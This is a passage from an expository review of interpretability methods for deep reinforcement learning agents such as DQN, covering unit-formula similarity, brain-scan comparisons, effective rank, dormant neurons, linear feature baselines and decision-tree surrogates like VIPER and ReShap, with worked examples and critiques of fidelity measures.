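If a unit is active in 100 states and a formula is true in 90, with 80 in common, then J is 80/110, or about 0.73.

One LunarLander unit matched "left leg down AND right leg down" with a similarity of 0.984. In Blackjack, one unit matched hands of 17 to 21 with a similarity of 0.92, and its weights favour sticking over hitting (taking another card). Another matched hands of 6 to 10 with a similarity of 0.79. Each unit of its activation lowers the value of sticking by 0.81 and the value of hitting by 0.35, so it favours hitting overall.

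Some of the best similarity scores are less impressive than they look, because a formula that is always true scores 0.95 for a unit that is active in 95% of states. The highest score among the published examples, 0.999, belongs to a five-part formula that covers any state with high altitude or fast movement to one side, plus many others. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the unit is active.

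Jiang and colleagues also found that the average similarity fell steadily as they made the layers wider, although all the networks solved the task. They think knowledge spreads over more units in a larger network, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They chose layers of 64 units for the main study partly because the method worked better at that width. DQN takes pixels as input and its last hidden layer has 512 units, so the matches should be worse on Atari if the trend continues.

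To check the formulas, the researchers moved the lander from the right of the landing pad to the left. A unit that matched "far to the right" switched off, and the agent changed from the left engine to the main one. This confirms that the unit responds to position, but not that it caused the change of engine, because moving the lander also alters the other units. Testing that would require leaving the lander in place and switching off only that unit.

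### A comparison with brain scans

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations in high-dimensional environments* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, to scan six people playing Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. They used the same kind of regression to predict the scans from the activations of DQN's hidden layers. The predictions worked in a network of sensory and motor regions that extends along the dorsal visual pathway, which handles location and movement, into the posterior parietal cortex.

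DQN and these brain regions therefore share some information about the game, but they don't necessarily process it in the same way. Both may simply encode the ball's position, and any model that does so would then predict some of the same activity. The match also doesn't show what DQN's units represent, since nobody has a full account of what the parietal cortex represents either.

### Effective rank

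A researcher can also measure how much variety the whole layer contains without identifying what its units represent. The activations for many states form a table with one row per state and one column for each of the layer's 512 units. If one unit's activation is always twice another's, the second column adds no information. The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, breaks the table into independent patterns across the units and gives each pattern a singular value that measures its strength.

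*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines the effective rank as the smallest number of patterns whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the total. If four patterns have singular values of 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 100. The first makes up 90% of it and the first two make up 99%, so the effective rank is 2.

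One study trained DQN on fixed recordings of Atari play (offline reinforcement learning). The effective rank fell after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Using four times as much data didn't prevent the decline. When DQN played the games itself, the rank fell sooner if it made more updates per step of play. In both settings, low rank generally went with poor scores.

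Kumar and colleagues attribute the fall in rank to bootstrapping. The rank didn't collapse when they trained the network on actual returns instead of its own estimates. It still collapsed when they started each round of training with fresh random weights, so a bad initialization or gradual damage to the weights doesn't fully explain it.

Their mathematical analysis shows how repeated rounds can favour a few patterns. In one simplified model, the table that turns rewards into Q-values after *k* rounds is, up to a fixed factor,

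M_k = I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹

where S stands for one round of discounting, moving to the next state and fitting. If S multiplies one pattern by 0.9 and another by 0.5, both have strength 1 after the first round. After the second, they have 1.9 and 1.5, and eventually they approach 10 and 2. The weaker pattern's relative strength has fallen to a fifth. Part of this lopsidedness is legitimate, because true Q-values also add up rewards over many future steps. But in a small grid world where Kumar and colleagues could calculate the true values, a network that learned those values directly kept a much higher rank.

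Patterns that the effective rank leaves out can still affect which action the network chooses. If two states have the representations (100, 101) and (101, 100), the singular values are 201 and 1. The first is 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 1. Yet an output with weights (1, −1) gives −1 in the first state and 1 in the second, which is enough to change the chosen action. Rectified activations are never negative, so a large shared average like this one can dominate the measure. Rescaling individual units can also change the effective rank, just as it changes distances on a t-SNE map.

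If low rank caused the poor scores, raising it should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

L_p = σ²_max − σ²_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. The penalty pushes the network to make its patterns more equal in strength. With a small offline dataset, it improved DQN in all 16 games they tried, with a median gain of 74.5%. When the agents collected their own experience, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues accept that the penalty treats a symptom and not the root cause.

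Even the offline gains don't settle whether rank was responsible, because the penalty also shrinks the largest activations, which could itself steady training. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues found a direct association between rank and performance only in restricted settings, and it disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. On this evidence, low rank often accompanies poor performance, but it doesn't reliably indicate it and hasn't been shown to cause it.

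### Dormant units

A layer can also lose capacity because some of its units stop responding. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by dividing its average activation by the average for its layer. If a layer's four units have average activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the layer's average is 2 and the units' scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0, only the last unit is dormant.

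A rectified unit that outputs zero on every screen gets no gradient, so training can't change its incoming weights. It can become active only if earlier layers change its inputs. Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in their DQN agents rose steadily during training, and that most units that became dormant stayed dormant. Removing these units didn't affect the score, so anyone explaining what a trained DQN does can start by setting them aside.

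Treating dormant units as unimportant is safe at a threshold of 0 but riskier above it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 20 in one state out of every thousand, just before the agent would lose a life, and 0 in the rest. Its mean activation is 0.02. If the layer's average is 2, the unit's score is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01, so it counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1, although it may determine the agent's few most important moves.

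Moving targets seem to be the main cause of dormant units. In an image-recognition task, the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time Sokar and colleagues shuffled them. DQN's targets also change throughout training, although the target network slows the changes. The number still rose when DQN learned from a fixed dataset, so the changing stream of screens is probably not the cause. It fell when they also replaced DQN's targets with fixed random ones.

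Their remedy, ReDo, periodically checks the network for dormant units, gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. A fully silent unit can then start learning again without changing the current Q-values. Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 games with different numbers of updates per step of play. DQN normally makes one update every four steps. With more frequent updates, its performance eventually collapsed, but agents using ReDo avoided the collapse and benefited from the extra updates. Doubling or quadrupling the width of the layers helped much less, and the share of dormant units stayed about the same.

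The evidence that dormant units do harm is stronger than the evidence that low rank does, because Sokar and colleagues also tried recycling other units. Recycling random units or the most active ones ruined performance, so fresh weights alone don't explain the gain from recycling dormant units. The harm is to further learning. When they trained a DQN with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, it got worse as training went on, while a new network kept improving.

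## Simpler models compared with the network

Removing a DQN's silent units leaves a smaller network that plays exactly as before. Researchers have also tried replacing the whole network with a simpler model. Some train the simpler model on the game itself and compare its score with DQN's to find out how much a deep network adds. Others fit it to a trained DQN, as a surrogate, and hope to infer the network's strategy from it.

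### Linear rivals with DQN's assumptions built in

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) built simpler models to explain DQN's success. They pointed out that DQN's design includes assumptions about Atari games. Convolution detects a pattern anywhere on the screen, the stack of frames shows movement, and small filters suit the small, blocky objects of early video games. They encoded these assumptions in fixed sets of yes-or-no features and trained a linear model on those features with SARSA(λ).

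B-PROS starts from the grid features that Bellemare and colleagues had used, which record the colours present in each tile of the screen, and adds the relative positions of colours. One feature, for example, is on whenever a yellow pixel is three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. B-PROST also compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which gives the learner information about movement. Blob-PROST first merges neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs", a crude form of object detection, then computes the same features for blobs on a finer grid.

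Liang and colleagues trained each learner 24 times per game, for 200 million emulator frames each time, as many as DQN had. The last column shows the number of games in which the average score of the 24 runs was higher than DQN's published score.

| Feature set | What it adds | Possible features | Games above DQN, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PROS | relative positions | 6.9 million | 15 |
| B-PROST | movement | 20.6 million | 15, and a tie in Pong |
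| Blob-PROST | simple object detection | 114.7 million | 21 |

The relative positions alone greatly helped linear learners. In an earlier test with much less training, B-PROS won Pong by about 5 points on average, while the best of Bellemare and colleagues' feature sets lost by 19. Adding movement raised the average score in 40 of the 49 games, but seldom by enough to overtake DQN.

Mnih and colleagues published only one DQN training run per game, which makes comparison awkward, so Liang and colleagues compared DQN with Blob-PROST in several ways. Blob-PROST's median run beat DQN in 21 games, and its best run beat DQN in 32. On average, 41% of Blob-PROST's runs in a game scored higher than DQN, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two methods were equally good. Liang and colleagues concluded that Blob-PROST is competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

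The test conditions gave each method a different advantage. Mnih and colleagues evaluated DQN repeatedly during training and reported results for its best weights, whereas Liang and colleagues used Blob-PROST's weights from the end of training. This difference matters in a game like Up 'n Down, where many Blob-PROST runs improved steadily and then collapsed. But Blob-PROST received all 128 colours, while DQN had to tell objects apart in greyscale.

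Although DQN and Blob-PROST perform similarly overall, their scores differ greatly in some games. DQN scored 57,997 in Star Gunner against Blob-PROST's 1,228, and 401 in Breakout against 47. Blob-PROST scored 3,390 in Frostbite against DQN's 328, and 778 in Montezuma's Revenge against 0. Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN does better when a game requires a view of the whole screen, which features about pairs of objects can't easily provide. In Breakout, for example, a tunnel is useful only once every brick in its path is gone. A weighted sum can add a little for each missing brick, but it can't add a bonus only when all of them are missing.

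The result suggests that in many games, the general kind of feature matters more than the specific features DQN learns, though similar scores don't show that DQN learned features like those in Blob-PROST. The result also helps explain why the linear layer in Mnih and colleagues' comparison did so badly, since much of its weakness came from working directly from the pixels.

Later results make the learned features look more valuable. Nikulin and colleagues' PPO agents, which used DQN's layers without an attention module, scored between 5 and 15 times as much as Blob-PROST in Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, but only slightly more in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The test conditions differed, so the exact gaps mean little, but a network of this design can clearly score higher than it did in 2015.

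### Distilling a network into a decision tree

A surrogate, unlike a rival, is meant to reproduce the network's choices, including the bad ones. Most surrogates pick actions themselves and can play the game. The Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process is a surrogate in a looser sense, since it summarises an agent's play.

A common choice is a decision tree, which works like a flowchart. Each node compares one variable with a threshold, such as "is the ball's height below 40?", and the answer determines which node comes next. The last node on each path, called a leaf, gives an action.

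The obvious way to build a decision tree that imitates the network is to record the network's games and fit the tree to the network's choices. But a mistake can take the tree to a state the network never visited, where the tree has had no training. Suppose each decision is worth one point, the tree makes a mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and it never scores again after its first mistake. In an episode of 100 decisions, it loses half a point on average. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, it loses about 48 points, almost a hundred times as much, because a mistake is more likely and there are more points left to lose after it.

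Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats these steps:

1. The current tree plays several games while the program records the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
2. The program runs the network on each recorded state and notes the action it would have taken.
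3. It adds these examples to a pool from all earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training sample from the pool, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
5. It fits a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, the program keeps the tree that performs best in a separate test. Steps 1 to 3 come from an older method, DAgger, and ensure that the tree trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. VIPER's main addition is step 4, in which the probability of drawing a state is proportional to

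w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where both the maximum and the minimum run over the available actions. In Mnih and colleagues' Pong example, all actions are worth about 0.7 while the ball is far away, so w is close to zero. When the ball is near, "up" may still be worth 0.7 while "down" is worth −0.9, which makes w equal to 1.6. If w is 0.01 in the earlier state, VIPER draws the later one 160 times as often.

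Bastani and colleagues used VIPER on a DQN that won every game of Pong 21–0. After 80 rounds of ten games each, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that also won every test game. With DAgger, the tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. Instead of the screen, the VIPER tree was given the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's paddle, all supplied by a separate program. The tree therefore does not show how DQN finds these objects in the picture.

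A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 comparisons, which is too many for a person to keep in mind. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A smaller tree might therefore play just as well, so the tree's size doesn't measure how complicated DQN's strategy is.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check their behavior. For five Pong states, they calculated how far the variables could change before the tree picked a different action, which took less than three seconds per state. The same check on a neural network trained on the same variables took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth. A guarantee from checking the tree doesn't extend to the DQN, which may behave differently in the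 same state.

### Training the surrogate alongside the network

VIPER copies a network that has already been trained. *XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023) instead trains the surrogate alongside the network and uses it in place of the target network. At regular intervals, the program replaces the surrogate with a new one, fitted to the main network's current Q-values on recent transitions from the replay memory. When training ends, the surrogate chooses the actions and the network is no longer needed. Researchers can also keep the earlier surrogates as a record of how the strategy developed.

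Kontogiannis and Vouros tested XDQN on air traffic management rather than Atari. Each agent represents a flight, described by 81 state variables, and chooses how long to delay take-off so that no sector of airspace gets too crowded. They report that XDQN performs similarly to DQN and that its surrogate models match the network well.

Researchers measure how closely a simpler model, or surrogate, matches the network in two ways: by the average error in its Q-values and by how often both models give the same action the highest Q-value. The two measures can give different results. If the network gives two actions Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9 and the surrogate gives them 4.9 and 5.0, each error is only 0.1 but the preferred action changes. If the surrogate gives them 8.0 and 7.9, each error is 3 but the preferred action is the same. In XDQN the errors matter even when the preferred action is the same,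 because the surrogate's Q-values become the network's training targets.

Because XDQN's surrogate helped to train the network, a close match between the two doesn't show that trees could match a DQN trained in the usual way. The surrogate uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and Kontogiannis and Vouros accept that this makes it hard to explain. They instead calculate how much each variable contributes to a Q-value, which is an after-the-fact explanation much like the ones researchers use for neural networks.

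### Readable boundaries for Ms. Pac-Man

Two more recent methods fit surrogates to agents that play Atari from the screen. Both start with a convolutional network that compresses each stack of frames into 16 numbers, called features. They then use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each feature contributes to the agent's output. Suppose there are two features, A and B, and the output is 0 with neither, 2 with only A, 4 with only B and 10 with both. A adds 2 on its own and 6 when B is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6, and the two values add up to the full output of 10.

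*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends a method that Li, Siddique and Cao designed for games with two actions. Qian and Zhao calculate Shapley values for states from 1,000 episodes and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they find a state about equally far from both centres and treat it as lying on the boundary between two actions. They label it with the action the agent takes there, then fit a simple model to the labelled states.

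Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, so there are 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs of actions and only 36 labelled states. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and turns the sums into probabilities, can have as many as 9 × 17 = 153 adjustable numbers, so many different settings could fit the 36 states equally well. It's also unclear why clusters of Shapley values should correspond to actions, or why the agent should be undecided in a state halfway between two clusters.

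Qian and Zhao report that the surrogates for DQN scored slightly below the network in Ms. Pac-Man. They also measured fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent pick the same action, and found that it did not correspond to the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression fitted to a PPO agent had a fidelity of 82.9% but played poorly. In Road Runner, a tree fitted to DQN had a fidelity of only 54.7% but scored higher than DQN.

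In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) drop the boundary states and fit the surrogates to every state in the recorded games. These are the returns of the surrogates for DQN, as a percentage of DQN's own:

| Game | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

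The linear regression was bound to perform poorly because it predicts an action's number and rounds it, even though the numbers are arbitrary labels. If the agent picks action 2 in half of a group of similar states and action 8 in the other half, the regression predicts action 5, which the agent never takes in those states.

In LunarLander, the tree agreed with DQN in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. It also earned nearly twice as much as DQN, so it can't be a faithful copy of DQN's strategy. Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants a simple agent to use, but for someone who wants to understand the network, a higher score than DQN's is a reason to doubt that the simpler model shows how DQN plays.

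Even 100% fidelity can be uninformative. In the Ms. Pac-Man test, the A2C agent took the same action throughout every recorded game, so any surrogate could match it perfectly.

The readable part of these surrogates is also small. In one example for a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, then selects action 7. The steps are easy to follow, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents, because a convolutional network computes it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this. They also cut the published trees to three levels for readability, but the scores come from the full trees.

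### When agreement is misleading

Researchers often treat high agreement as evidence that a surrogate explains the network. The table compares three surrogates over a hypothetical episode of 1,000 decisions, in which 20 are critical, meaning that a wrong move ends the game, and the other 980 hardly matter. Each surrogate disagrees with the network 50 times on average, which is 95% agreement. The comparison assumes that errors at different critical moments are independent.

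| Average number of disagreements | Error rate at critical moments | Chance of surviving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 routine, 0 critical | 0% | 100% |
| 49 routine, 1 critical | 5% | 36% |
| 40 routine, 10 critical | 50% | about one in a million |

This assumes that agreement stays at 95% throughout. If researchers measured agreement only on states from the network's own games, it may be much lower in the states the surrogate reaches after a mistake.

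Bastani and colleagues prove a formula for the total cost of these errors. If the tree plays an episode, its expected shortfall against the network is

expected sum over the episode of [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *a* is the tree's action, and V and Q are the true undiscounted values if the network chooses the actions afterwards. Fifty disagreements that each lower the expected return by 0.01 lower it by 0.5 in total, less than a single disagreement that lowers it by 1.6. VIPER's weighting follows from this idea, but it uses the network's own Q-values, which may be wrong.

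A surrogate that agrees more often with the original policy can even perform worse than one that agrees less often. Bastani and colleagues give an example equivalent to a long corridor. The best reward, say 30, is behind a door near the left end, and a reward of 29.5 is at the right end. The original policy walks left and goes through the door. A surrogate that always walks left disagrees with the original policy only at the door, but earns nothing because it walks past, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5.

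A surrogate can also match the network's score and still have faults that the network doesn't. Bastani and colleagues trained a network by another method on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests, but their verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position. This fits Rudin's objection that an imperfect imitation must be wrong somewhere, although here a computer could find the error.

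Even perfect agreement on ordinary games wouldn't show that the tree and the network use the same information. The tree for Atari Pong has no access to the opponent's paddle, but Blüml and colleagues' DQN went from winning to losing when they stopped the opponent from following the ball. If Bastani and colleagues' DQN relied on the opponent in the same way, the tree could still reproduce its choices from the ball's position, because the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball in ordinary play. Someone reading the tree could then wrongly conclude that the network relies on the ball's position.

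To test this, researchers could also give VIPER the opponent's position and include games in which the opponent moves independently of the ball. If the network relies on the opponent, a tree could then match it only by using the opponent's position too. Researchers could also keep some altered games out of the training data and check whether the tree makes the same mistakes as the network in those games.
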